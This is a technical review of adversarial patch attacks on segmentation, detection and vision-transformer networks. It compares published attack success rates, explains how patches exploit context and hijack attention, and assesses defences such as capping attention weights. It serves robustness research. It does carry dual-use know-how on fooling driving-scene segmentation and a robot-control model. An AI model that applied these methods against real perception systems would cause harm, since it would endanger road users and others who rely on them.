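For the main experiment, Nakka and Salzmann chose 150 Cityscapes validation images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the area, and resized them to 512×1024 pixels. They tried to make the network label all moving objects, including people, as the nearest background class by changing only static scenery at least $d$ pixels from any such object. The table, from the 2020 published version of their paper, gives the share of targeted pixels that took the attacker's label when the perturbation was bounded in $\ell_\infty$ norm.

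| Network | Main source of context | Clean mIoU | $d=0$ | $d=50$ | $d=100$ | $d=150$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Backbone only | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolution | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Pyramid pooling | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned links between all positions | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

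The attack stopped once it had fooled 90% of the targeted pixels, so the three values of 90% are a ceiling and can't be used to rank those networks. From 100 pixels outwards, the order is clear and matches the routes described above. The networks that pool or link across the whole image remain vulnerable at distances where FCN is almost unaffected.

These figures understate the damage because they count a pixel only if it takes the label the attacker wanted. The supplement to Nakka and Salzmann's preprint also gives the percentage of pixels that changed from their original label to any other. At 100 pixels, this was 97% for PSANet, 86% for PSPNet, 53% for DANet, 5% for DRN and 0% for FCN.

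FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all use ResNet-50, whereas DANet uses the deeper ResNet-101 and DRN uses a smaller dilated backbone. The comparison of FCN with PSPNet and PSANet is therefore the least affected by backbone differences, and it also shows the largest gap.

FCN's 0% arises because distant pixels influence its predictions too weakly to help an attacker. Counting through the layers of a standard ResNet-50 gives a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, or over 200 in each direction, so many of the perturbed pixels lay inside it. At a distance of 100 pixels, the attack still changed a few labels, and FCN's predictions on the attacked and clean images overlapped with an mIoU of 0.98. The overlap reached 1.00 only at 150 pixels. The effective receptive field would probably predict these results better than the theoretical one, but Nakka and Salzmann didn't measure it.

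Moving the perturbation away also leaves fewer pixels to change. In the preprint's results against FCN, the largest colour change was 0.38 at distances of 50, 100 and 150 pixels, but the $\ell_2$ norm, which grows with the square root of the perturbed area, fell from 43.4 to 33.5 and then to 22.2. If the typical change per pixel stayed the same, the attacker had very roughly 60% as much area at 100 pixels as at 50, and a quarter as much at 150. Part of the decline along each row of the table therefore comes from the smaller area. Comparisons down a column avoid this problem because the mask was nearly the same for every network.

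The perturbations in this test were also large. Nakka and Salzmann describe their attacks as imperceptible, but the budget here was 0.5 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. At 100 pixels, the largest change averaged between 0.25 and 0.44 depending on the network, or 8 to 14 times the usual 8/255. They also ran fainter attacks, but these could alter any static pixel, including those touching the objects, so they don't show how far a faint perturbation reaches. At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, these attacks succeeded on 29% of targeted pixels in FCN, 56% in DRN, 79% in DANet and 85% in both PSPNet and PSANet. FCN, the plain network, is therefore also the most robust of the five at a small budget.

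Repeating the experiment with an $\ell_2$ budget gave a similar order at 100 pixels, with 2% for FCN, 3% for DRN, 26% for DANet and 66% for PSANet. PSPNet's result is uncertain because the published table gives 23%, while the preprint's supplement gives 56%. The published entry seems likely to be a copying error, since its mIoU and success rate are the same as those for PSPNet's $\ell_\infty$ result at 150 pixels.

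These results all come from PGD with cross-entropy and at most 100 iterations, and a stronger attack might raise some of the numbers. But weak optimisation is unlikely to explain FCN's 0%, because an $\ell_\infty$ attack takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is small, and the perturbations against FCN were larger than those against PSPNet and PSANet. Wide context may make networks harder to optimise against, in which case a stronger attack would widen the gap between those networks and FCN.

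### Context or accuracy

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks because they exploit more context. Their data support the role of context much better than the role of accuracy. DRN has a slightly lower clean mIoU than FCN (0.64 against 0.66), yet the attack fooled it more often at every distance. PSANet is marginally less accurate than PSPNet, but at a distance of 150 pixels the attack succeeded on twice as many of its pixels. DANet beats FCN by only 0.01 in clean mIoU, far too little to explain a gap of 43 points at 100 pixels.

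In a stronger counterexample from the preprint, Nakka and Salzmann retrained U-Net, an older encoder-decoder design, and reached a clean mIoU of only 33.7%. The attack still succeeded on 60% of its targeted pixels at a distance of 100, matching PSPNet, and on 47% at 150, matching PSANet. U-Net's contracting path gathers wide context, which fits the explanation. But a network this inaccurate may be fragile for other reasons, so the result is stronger evidence against accuracy as the cause than for context.

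Designers add context to improve accuracy, so more accurate networks can also be more vulnerable without either property causing the other.

### Reach and vulnerability

FCN loses its advantage when the attacker can change nearby pixels. The attack succeeded on 64% of its targeted pixels when the perturbation reached the edges of the objects, but on only 2% when there was a 50-pixel gap between the perturbation and the objects. When Nakka and Salzmann attacked the whole image, FCN misclassified 90% of all pixels, compared with 83% for PSPNet, 92% for PSANet and 82% for DANet. But FCN needed a larger perturbation, with a maximum colour change of 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the others.

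Context therefore explains how far a perturbation reaches better than it explains why perturbations work. Wider context may still add to the underlying weakness, since FCN was the hardest of the four to fool even with the whole image available. But that gap was only a factor of about two in perturbation size, which is small compared with the difference between 0% and 65% at a distance.

### Small regions and universal patches

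An attacker in the street could hardly repaint all the static scenery. To find the most useful places, Nakka and Salzmann divided the scenery into rectangles of 60×120 pixels and added a penalty to the objective:

$$\lambda_2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|M_t\odot\delta\|_2+\lambda_1\|\delta\|_2^2$$

$M_t$ selects one of the $T$ rectangles. The first term sums the norms without squaring them, which tends to drive the perturbation in whole rectangles to zero instead of shrinking it evenly everywhere. The attack then keeps the rectangles with the strongest perturbations and optimises again inside them, without the first term.

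They also trained universal patches, each designed for one network and placed at the centre of any image. They optimised each patch on 100 Cityscapes images, with colour changes of up to 0.3, and tested it on 400 others. These attacks were untargeted and aimed at the whole scene, including the pixels under the patch, so they are not strictly indirect.

| Network | Sparse attack, 25% of scenery | Sparse attack, 5% of scenery | Universal patch, 2.3% of image | Universal patch, 9% of image |
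|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| DRN | 23% | 4.5% | 8% | 28% |
| DANet | 64% | 21% | 10% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 70% | 21% | 11% | 83% |
| PSANet | 78% | 44% | 60% | 90% |

The sparse columns give the share of moving-object pixels relabelled as the attacker wanted, and the patch columns give the share of all pixels that changed label.

A patch covering 2.3% of the image barely affects PSPNet but changes most of PSANet's output, so Nakka and Salzmann's statement that both networks are vulnerable to a patch of this size fits PSANet much better. The larger patch ruins PSPNet's output. PSPNet's pooling may average a small patch away, while PSANet's learned links don't average in this way. Nakka and Salzmann didn't test this explanation.

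They also describe the damage to FCN as limited to the attacked area, which is not quite right. The largest patch covered 9% of the image but changed 18% of the labels, so at least half of the changed pixels lay outside the patch, probably in a margin around it.

The results on Pascal VOC are less consistent. With perturbations confined to 5% of the background, the sparse attack succeeded on 69% of foreground pixels in PSANet and 12% in FCN. But its success against PSANet was higher with 10% of the background (80%) than with 25% (68%), even though a larger area gives the attacker more freedom. This may be because the objective also penalises the size of the perturbation. Whatever the cause, the search wasn't finding the most damaging perturbation, so these success rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. A universal patch covering 1% of the image did slightly less damage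 to PSANet than to FCN (4% against 6%), and PSANet was clearly more vulnerable only when the patch covered at least 4% of the image.

### Patches that change a distant object

*IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) developed a patch that makes a network predict a chosen class at a chosen location elsewhere in the image, such as pavement in the middle of a road. The proposed explanation is that the patch imitates contextual evidence. Water raises a network's confidence that a nearby shape is a boat, and a patch that affects the features in the same way could do likewise. The patch can't produce a distant object on a blank image, which supports this explanation because the patch seems to need real scene content to work.

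The journal version, *IPatch* (2023), tests 37 networks built from five architectures and eight encoders, all trained on the CamVid dataset of street scenes. The attack's average success rate on the four most susceptible classes was up to 93%, depending on the network. However, Mirsky left the patch's colour values unclipped to study how far its influence could extend, so the values could exceed what a printer or camera can produce. The 93% figure therefore shows that a patch can change predictions for distant pixels, but it doesn't establish that a printed patch could do the same.

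All five architectures were susceptible, but PSPNet was the least so, which counts against a simple explanation based on pyramid pooling. The attacker's goal may matter. Pooling sends the same shift to every position in a region, which suits an attack that corrupts a whole scene but gives little control over one spot. This is a conjecture, although Nakka and Salzmann's targeted attack on PSPNet did change moving objects while preserving the background.

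*Delving into the Remote Adversarial Patch in Semantic Segmentation*, a 2021 workshop paper, reports that attacks on networks with different receptive field sizes reduced mIoU by 30% to 100%. It attributes the risk to large receptive fields. It also describes a physical test in which a patch printed on the road removed a vehicle from the network's output, at positions the attacker didn't know in advance.

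### Simulated and printed patches

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found much less effect on distant pixels in the physical world. They first tested digital patches on Cityscapes, optimised to work across changes in position, scale and noise. A patch covering about 4% of the image reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 0.23, whereas a random patch of the same size left it at 0.73. For two networks built for speed, the figures were 0.50 and 0.67 (ICNet) and 0.59 and 0.71 (DDRNet). All three networks have almost equal clean mIoU, between 0.78 and 0.79, which is further evidence that accuracy doesn't explain the difference in vulnerability. However, the networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of context.

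The effect shrank in CARLA, a driving simulator, where Nesti and colleagues put patches on virtual billboards measuring 3.75 by 7.5 metres. Across three scenes and three networks, even patches optimised for the exact billboard and camera positions lowered mIoU by at most 13 points compared with a random patch, and often by less than 5. Patches optimised without variation in position or noise, which had been the strongest on Cityscapes, had almost no effect.

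Finally, Nesti and colleagues printed a patch as a 1×2 metre poster and photographed it from a car. The poster altered a sizeable area of ICNet's output, but regions far from it did not change, and the effect weakened as the poster moved away from the camera. The test was narrow because they describe ICNet as the most robust of their networks on Cityscapes and did not try the poster on PSPNet, which their digital patches damaged most. The poster would also have filled only a small part of each frame, and PSPNet's results with small patches suggest that the patch's area matters a great deal.

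Printed patches can work well when they touch their target. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch, optimised in simulation and attached to a real cylinder, that made a network label the cylinder as a cube. Printing and photographing a patch therefore doesn't necessarily destroy its effect. Changing predictions elsewhere in a real scene seems harder, and the evidence on that conflicts, since the 2021 workshop paper reports a success and Nesti and colleagues report a failure.

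### Limiting a network's use of context

Restricting context in a single network, then checking whether attacks on distant pixels still work, tests the role of context more directly than comparing published networks does. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) did this in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* with YOLOv2, which draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. YOLOv2 processes the whole image in one pass, and the receptive fields of its final layer span the image.

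In one experiment, researchers used a patch to try to stop an object detector from recognising one class of object. They placed the 100×100 patch in the top-left corner of 416×416 images from Pascal VOC, using only images in which no object of the attacked class overlapped with it. They discarded false detections at the patch itself, so that the score would reflect only the objects the patch made the detector miss. Optimising a patch separately for each image lowered mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, from 76.0 to 55.4. White patches and random noise had no harmful effect.

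Saha and colleagues then trained one patch per class to work on unseen images. They also compared several ways of reducing the detector's dependence on context, optimising new patches against each version of the detector.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean mAP | mAP with patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Penalty on influence from outside the object | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
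| Training on objects pasted into other scenes | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| 1×1 filters in the later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | none |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |

The crudest intervention replaces the detector's later filters with 1×1 filters, which greatly shortens its reach because each filter covers only one position at a time. The patch then had no effect, which is strong evidence that it had worked through long-range connections. Clean mAP fell by 17.3 points. Saha and colleagues note that some of this loss may come from the smaller number of weights. The restriction also hurts detection of large objects, which requires a wide view.

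Their preferred method keeps the architecture and changes the training. For a detected object of class $c$ with score $y^c$, it measures how strongly each position in an intermediate layer influences the score:

$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad \hat\beta_{ij}=\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. Training adds the loss $-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$, where $B$ is the object's bounding box, which rewards the detector for using evidence from inside the box. The method removed nearly half of the patch's effect and lowered clean mAP by only 0.76 points.

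Some of that gain could be gradient masking, because the patch optimiser follows gradients and the defence trains certain gradients to be small. Two other results make it less likely that masking explains all of it. A penalty on the gradient at the input pixels should hamper the attacker more directly, but it still left a loss of 16.8 points. Training on objects pasted into unrelated scenes doesn't explicitly constrain the gradients, yet it reduced the patch's effect even further, to 5.3 points. That training also lowered clean mAP by 11.2 points, so the detector had evidently been getting a good deal of its accuracy from context.

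This is the best causal evidence so far that a patch influences predictions through context, but it comes from a pre-2020 detector. Adapting the method to segmentation would take some thought, because a pixel of road or sky has no bounding box, or any other obvious boundary, beyond which evidence should not count.

### Newer networks

Some recent work argues instead that context helps segmentation networks resist attacks. *SegTrans* (2025), which develops attacks that transfer between networks, argues that segmentation networks use context to correct misclassified objects, making adversarial examples less effective. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) likewise argues that neighbouring pixels and global relationships smooth out local errors. This is compatible with context also making networks vulnerable if clean surroundings can repair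 a local error and perturbed surroundings can cause one. Both papers use the idea to motivate a new attack, but a stronger attack doesn't by itself show that context had made earlier attacks less effective.

Patches still work on newer designs. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a Cityscapes example in which a patch made for PIDNet, a fast recent network, causes errors beyond the pixels it covers. *OmniPatch* (2026) reports a universal patch that is effective against both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Neither paper separates damage far from the patch from damage around its edges. The distance test does, but apparently no one has published a repeat of it on the networks of 2025 and 2026.

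## How attention spreads a patch's influence

PSANet and DANet, from the distance test on older networks, use learned links on top of a convolutional backbone to gather distant context. Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional backbones in many newer networks, use such links throughout. Self-attention, the calculation behind these links, is simple enough to show how a small patch can affect every position in an image and how a designer might limit the effect.

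### Queries, keys and weights

A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each tile into a vector known as a token. A 512×512 image gives 1,024 tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares every query with every key and uses the resulting scores to mix the values:

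$$A_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{e^{A_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{A_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Each row of the softmax matrix $M$ sums to 1, and $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the output at position $i$, however far apart the tokens are.

Suppose a patch covers token $p$. The patch can change the value $v_p$, but this alters $y_i$ only in proportion to $M_{ip}$, which is about 0.001 if 1,024 tokens share the weight equally. The patch can also change the key $k_p$ and so raise the weight itself. If its score leads all the others by $s$, and the others are equal, then

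$$M_{ip}=\frac{e^s}{e^s+N-1},\qquad s=\log\frac{(N-1)\,M_{ip}}{1-M_{ip}}$$

With 1,024 tokens, a lead of 6.93 gives the patch half of the weight, and a lead of 9.13 gives it 90%.

To affect the whole image, one key has to score highly with almost every query. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can be easy. The queries in a layer often form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a single key towards the query cluster raises its score with most queries. In the paper's simulations, the attack needed a smaller perturbation when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the inputs were further from zero on average. Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices was 61,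 compared with 0.8 before training.

Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues split an attention layer's gradient into a part that passes through the values and a part that passes through the weights, and found that the second part was typically about 20 times smaller. They therefore added a loss term that raises the patch's scores before the softmax, where the gradient is larger. On ImageNet classification, they put a 16×16 patch, the size of one token, in the top-left corner. PGD with momentum cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 3.1% with cross-entropy alone, and to 0.1% with the extra term. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, kept 49.0%, although a patch in the centre might have lowered its accuracy more.

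Lovisotto and colleagues' results on DETR, an object detector that passes convolutional features to a transformer, are closer to dense prediction. They excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the score reflected objects elsewhere. With a ResNet-101 backbone, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered mAP from 54.4 to 31.8 when optimised with cross-entropy alone, and to 2.1 when the extra term was added. Optimising only the attention in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output, worked just as well. Redirecting attention was therefore enough to disable this detector, though the same attack was much weaker against the ResNet-50 version.

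### Receptive fields and a corner patch

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, looked for the same weakness in segmentation. They first estimated each network's effective receptive field from the gradient of the output at the central pixel:

$$\sum_{c}\frac{\partial Y_{H/2,\,W/2,\,c}}{\partial X}$$

$X$ is the image, $H$ and $W$ are its height and width, and $c$ runs over the classes. Yuan and colleagues define $Y$ as the predicted probabilities, but these always sum to 1, so the gradient would be zero everywhere. They presumably used the raw class scores instead. They averaged the result over 1,000 validation images from ADE20K and plotted it as a map. The field was small with a ConvNeXt backbone, which has no attention, and covered almost the whole image with a ViT backbone. Swin, a transformer that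 computes attention only inside small windows and shifts the windows between layers, was in between.

These maps show the effect of tiny changes to clean images. A patch makes large changes, and the gradient through the attention weights is usually small, so the maps may understate how far a patch's influence can spread in a transformer.

Yuan and colleagues placed a 150×150 patch in the lower right corner and optimised it for each image, using 400 iterations of Xie and colleagues' dense adversary generation. If the images were 512×512 pixels, a common size for ADE20K, the patch covered 8.6% of the area. They set two targets. "Permute" replaces each class in the image with a random class that doesn't appear there, which keeps the outlines of objects. "Strip" replaces the whole label map with stripes of absent classes. The table gives the mIoU between the network's output and the attacker's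 target, as a percentage, so a high number means the attacker succeeded.

| Segmentation head | Backbone | Attention | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | ConvNeXt | None | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| FCN | ResNet-101 | None | 7.01 | 7.05 |
| FPN | PoolFormer | None | 9.57 | 9.47 |
| UPerNet | Swin | Local | 20.81 | 16.52 |
| SeMask | Swin | Local | 29.25 | 26.11 |
| Non-local | ResNet-50 | Global | 40.42 | 38.66 |
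| Segmenter | ViT | Global | 74.57 | 64.21 |
| UPerNet | DeiT | Global | 79.16 | 85.11 |

The patch's location made little difference. On SegFormer, another transformer with global attention, agreement with the Permute target stayed between 46.6% and 52.4% whether the patch was in a corner, in the centre or at a random position.

### Is attention the cause?

Yuan and colleagues mainly compare ConvNeXt (5.86%), Swin (29.25%) and ViT (74.57%), but those three networks also have different heads. The three UPerNet rows all use the same head, and they show the same order with an even wider gap. The backbones still differ in size, pretraining and much else.

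UPerNet's head includes the pyramid pooling from PSPNet, so even the ConvNeXt version can carry information across the whole image. The attacker gained almost no control through this pooling. Permute requires a particular wrong label at each position, so the result supports the earlier conjecture that pooling lets an attacker affect distant predictions but not choose their labels precisely. Attention is more flexible because its weights are computed separately for each query.

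PoolFormer keeps the general layout of a transformer but replaces attention with pooling over small neighbourhoods, and its agreement is only 9.57%. So the rest of the transformer design is not enough to produce the weakness. However, replacing attention also removes long-range links, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

The closest to a controlled comparison is between the non-local network and FCN. Both use a ResNet, but the non-local network adds global attention. Agreement with the Permute target was 40.42% for the non-local network and 7.01% for FCN. Depth probably doesn't explain the gap, because FCN had the deeper ResNet-101, which should, if anything, let a patch affect more of the image. Using a ResNet-50 in both networks would have removed this difference in depth.

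As in the distance test, agreement with the attacker's target understates the damage. In a second run, UPerNet with Swin had an agreement of 22.75%, but only 41.6% of the pixels outside the patch kept their correct labels, about half the clean figure of 82.3%. Yuan and colleagues don't report this figure for the networks without attention, so the total damage to those networks is unknown. The baselines also vary between the paper's tables, usually by a few points, though the non-local network's Strip result is 38.66% in one and 28.66% in another.

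Patches that must work on any image produce a less regular ranking. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* trained a 200×200 patch for each of seven networks and placed it at the centre of Cityscapes images. SegFormer's mIoU was 0.81 with a random patch and 0.45 with its own trained patch. Three sizes of the convolutional PIDNet lost only 0.09 to 0.13, but BiSeNetV2, also convolutional, fell from 0.68 to 0.30, slightly more than SegFormer. In the example images, the damage stayed mostly near the patch in convolutional networks and spread to distant regions in SegFormer. Those examples did not include BiSeNetV2, whose large loss is hard to explain by purely local damage from a patch covering 1.9% of the image.

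A patch does not always damage a network with global attention more than one without it. *OmniPatch* optimised one patch jointly against SegFormer and the smallest PIDNet, with a loss term intended to draw the transformer's attention to the patch. SegFormer's mIoU fell from 0.74 to 0.68, while PIDNet's fell further, from 0.87 to 0.73. The two falls aren't strictly comparable, because SegFormer received smaller versions of the images due to limited computing resources.

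### Why classification gave the opposite answer

Mao and colleagues had earlier found that Swin's local attention made classifiers less robust than ViT's global attention when the attacker could perturb the whole image. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to both the attack and the task. A classifier can reach the right answer from a few distinctive regions, and if noise ruins those, global attention lets it use others. Segmentation needs a correct label for every pixel. When an attack damages only one corner of the image, global attention has little to repair and can spread the damage to clean regions.

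Because the attack and the task changed together, this comparison doesn't show which matters more. The classification results from Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that the attack does, since the vision transformers they tested were less robust than ResNet-50 under a patch, with no change of task. *PatchGuard* (2025) supports the same conclusion in a dense task, anomaly localisation. It reports lower vulnerability on images where the last layer spread its attention over more tokens, and argues that an attack is easier when a few tokens hold most of the weight. A successful patch concentrates the weight on itself in this way, so wide attention may be safe as long as no small group of tokens can dominate it.

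### Capping the weight of a token

The Robust Attention Mechanism, which Yuan and colleagues propose as a defence, limits how dominant one token can become. Its main part, max attention suppression, replaces each score $A_{ij}$ with

$$A'_{ij}=\frac12\left(\frac{A_{ij}}{1+|A_{ij}|}+1\right)U,\qquad U=\log\frac{(N-1)\,T}{1-T}$$

before the softmax. $T$ is the largest weight that the designer will allow. The fraction $A/(1+|A|)$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the new score lies between 0 and $U$, whatever the patch does to the old one. The limit $U$ is the lead that a token needs over all the others to reach a weight of $T$.

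The proof considers the worst case. A token's weight rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise, so it is greatest when its own score is $U$ and all the others are 0:

$$M_{ik}\le\frac{e^U}{e^U+(N-1)}=\frac{(N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}}{(N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}+(N-1)}=T$$

For $N=1{,}024$ and $T=0.1$, the ratio inside the logarithm is $1{,}023\times0.1/0.9\approx113.7$, and $U\approx4.73$. The largest possible weight is $113.7/(113.7+1{,}023)=0.1$. Raw scores of 0, 10 and 100 become 2.37, 4.52 and 4.71, so an attacker who raises a raw score from 10 to 100 increases the resulting score by less than 0.2.

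The bound applies to one token, but a 150×150 patch covers the area of about 88 tokens of 16×16 pixels. If all 88 had the maximum score and the other 936 had the minimum, the patch's combined weight at $T=0.1$ would be

$$\frac{88\times113.7}{88\times113.7+936}\approx0.91$$

Yuan and colleagues used $T=0.3$ in their experiments, for which the same calculation gives 0.98. Even if the other tokens had raw scores of 0 instead of the minimum, the patch would hold about two thirds of the weight. The cap also doesn't limit the value vectors or the damage that builds up over many layers. It makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee that the output stays correct.

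The other part, random attention dropout, sets each entry of $M$ to zero with probability $p=0.5$. Networks normally use dropout only in training, but this defence keeps it on at test time to remove some of the patch's influence at random. A patch of 88 tokens will almost always keep about half of its links to a given position, so the dropout probably helps little against a patch of this size.

### Gains and costs

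Yuan and colleagues trained networks on ADE20K with and without the mechanism. The table gives percentages under the Permute attack before and after they added it. The last column covers only pixels outside the patch.

| Network | Clean mIoU | Agreement with target | Pixels still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, ResNet-50 | 42.1 → 42.0 | 40.4 → 14.6 | 9.1 → 25.6 |
| SegFormer | 48.3 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 33.7 | 7.6 → 13.9 |
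| Segmenter, ViT | 49.7 → 49.1 | 70.4 → 53.8 | – |
| UPerNet, DeiT | 45.4 → 44.7 | 79.2 → 51.7 | – |
| SeMask, Swin | 49.4 → 48.6 | 30.6 → 18.3 | 34.5 → 45.1 |
| UPerNet, Swin | 47.6 → 46.8 | 22.8 → 14.3 | 41.6 → 49.5 |

Changing the attention calculation reduced the attacker's control in every network and lowered clean mIoU by less than one point. This is better evidence about attention than the comparison between architectures, because the backbone and head stayed the same. The protection was modest, though, since SegFormer still mislabelled 86% of the pixels outside the patch.

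Nearly all of the benefit came from the cap. For SegFormer, agreement with the target fell from 49.3% to 34.1% with the cap alone, to 46.8% with the dropout alone and to 33.7% with both. Applying the dropout before the cap left agreement at 45.6%, so the order matters. Of the limits tested, from 0.2 to 0.6, $T=0.3$ worked best. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a lower limit makes it hard for the network to tell tokens apart.

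The mechanism helped less against larger patches, which is consistent with the calculation for 88 tokens. It reduced agreement by 57% for a patch 100 pixels wide (from 31.7% to 13.7%), but by only 23% for one 175 pixels wide (from 55.6% to 42.7%).

A simpler way to flatten attention is to divide all the scores by a fixed number, known as a temperature. In Segmenter, this lowered agreement from 70.4% to 57.0%, but it also lowered clean mIoU by 4.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the capped version. Dividing the scores doesn't cap a token's weight, so a patch can offset the division with a higher score.

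The results were similar for an untargeted attack on Cityscapes with a 100×100 patch. SegFormer's mIoU under attack was 23.6% without the mechanism and 32.7% with it. DDC-AT, the adversarial training method from 2021, reached 32.9% but took about three times as long to train.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Yuan and colleagues tested ten attacks, some of them adaptive. One adds a term that maximises the variance of the attention matrix, and another adds one that maximises the weight of the patch. A third, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over random changes, which should help against the dropout.

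The attacks with attention terms were mostly weaker than the plain one. On the defended UPerNet with DeiT, plain dense adversary generation reached 51.7% agreement with the Permute target, while the two versions with attention terms reached 37.1% and 39.1%. An attacker could recover the plain attack by setting the weight of the extra term to zero, so a well-tuned adaptive attack should not do much worse. The low numbers suggest poor tuning, so they are weak evidence that the defence can withstand an informed attacker.

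The extra terms also act on the attention weights after the softmax, where Lovisotto and colleagues found the gradients to be small. The cap, $A/(1+|A|)$, may shrink them further, because its slope is $1/(1+|A|)^2$, or 1/121 at a score of 10. Some of the apparent robustness could therefore be gradient masking. An attack on the raw scores, adapted from Lovisotto and colleagues, avoids both problems, but it reached only 34.1% on the defended SegFormer, compared with 37.5% for PGD. The same attack had made little difference on the undefended network, perhaps because a patch this large is already effective without it.

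AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for classifiers that includes one that doesn't use gradients, was the strongest attack against every defended network in this test. It reached 39.1% on SegFormer with the mechanism and 58.4% without it. This 19-point gap makes it unlikely that masking explains the whole effect. None of the ten attacks combined AutoAttack's stronger search with averaging over the dropout, which would be the natural next test.

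### Segmentation foundation models

The networks in these experiments had clean mIoU between 42% and 50% on ADE20K. *DINOv3* (2025), a vision transformer pretrained for many tasks, reached 63.0% with a frozen backbone and a trained decoder. Recent attacks on models of this generation seldom isolate the effect of attention, and most perturb the whole image.

One such attack targets SAM3, a 2025 model that segments every instance of a concept named in a text prompt. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, trained a single perturbation on 100 images with a budget of 8/255. It lowered the average precision of the masks from 59.4% to 18.7% across five datasets. Of the loss terms they removed individually, the one that pushes image features away from their clean values weakened the attack most when removed. The shared image encoder is therefore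 a weak point, but the result doesn't show whether attention carries errors from one region to another.

Results for ViT or Swin may not apply directly to this family. The largest encoder of the original SAM has 28 layers of attention within windows and only 4 with global attention, according to *A Distributed Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025). A patch could influence distant windows in that encoder only through the four global layers. Capping the attention weights in those layers and repeating the corner-patch attack would directly test the mechanism.

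Some segmentation decoders, including the one in *DINOv3*, use deformable attention, in which each query attends to a few sampled positions instead of every key. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that patch attacks on ordinary attention don't carry over to this design, although a separate patch attack can redirect the sampled positions. The paper introduces an attack on object detectors that disrupts the encoder's attention with a faint perturbation rather than a patch, so a defence aimed only at dominant patch tokens might miss it.

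*Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds trained tokens to the input of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and reports much better segmentation on attacked ADE20K images. It suggests that attacks also exploit a few extremely large activations, which the tokens bring back to normal. However, the attacker did not know about the tokens, so the test was not adaptive.

The most direct recent measurement of how a patch changes attention comes from robotics. *DRIFT* (2026) attacked a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, and recorded how much attention went from the word "bowl" to the patch's location. That location contained 3.5% of the image tokens and received 1.7% of the word's attention in the clean image and 28% to 33% with the patch present, over the first three steps of a failed attempt to pick up the bowl.

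## When too little context is the cause

In optical flow, a patch can also ruin predictions far from it, but the best-tested explanation is nearly the opposite of the one for segmentation. The most vulnerable network uses too little of the image when it compares the two frames. Some researchers argue that decoders also need more context when they enlarge their feature maps, though the evidence for that is weaker.

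### Optical flow and the correlation layer

An optical flow network predicts a vector $(u_i,v_i)$ for the movement of each pixel $i$ between two video frames. The usual measure of accuracy is the end-point error (EPE), the average distance in pixels between the predicted vector and the true one $(u_i^*,v_i^*)$:

$$\mathrm{EPE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{(u_i-u_i^*)^2+(v_i-v_i^*)^2}$$

Many of these networks work by matching. An encoder turns each frame into a map of feature vectors, and a correlation layer compares the vector $f_i$ at position $i$ in the first frame with the vectors $g_{i+d}$ around the same position in the second:

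$$c(i,d)=f_i\cdot g_{i+d}$$

A high value of $c(i,d)$ means that the content at $i$ probably moved by $d$. Later layers turn these values into a flow field. This is easy if $c(i,d)$ has one clear peak and hard if many displacements match equally well. Segmentation networks have no such matching step.

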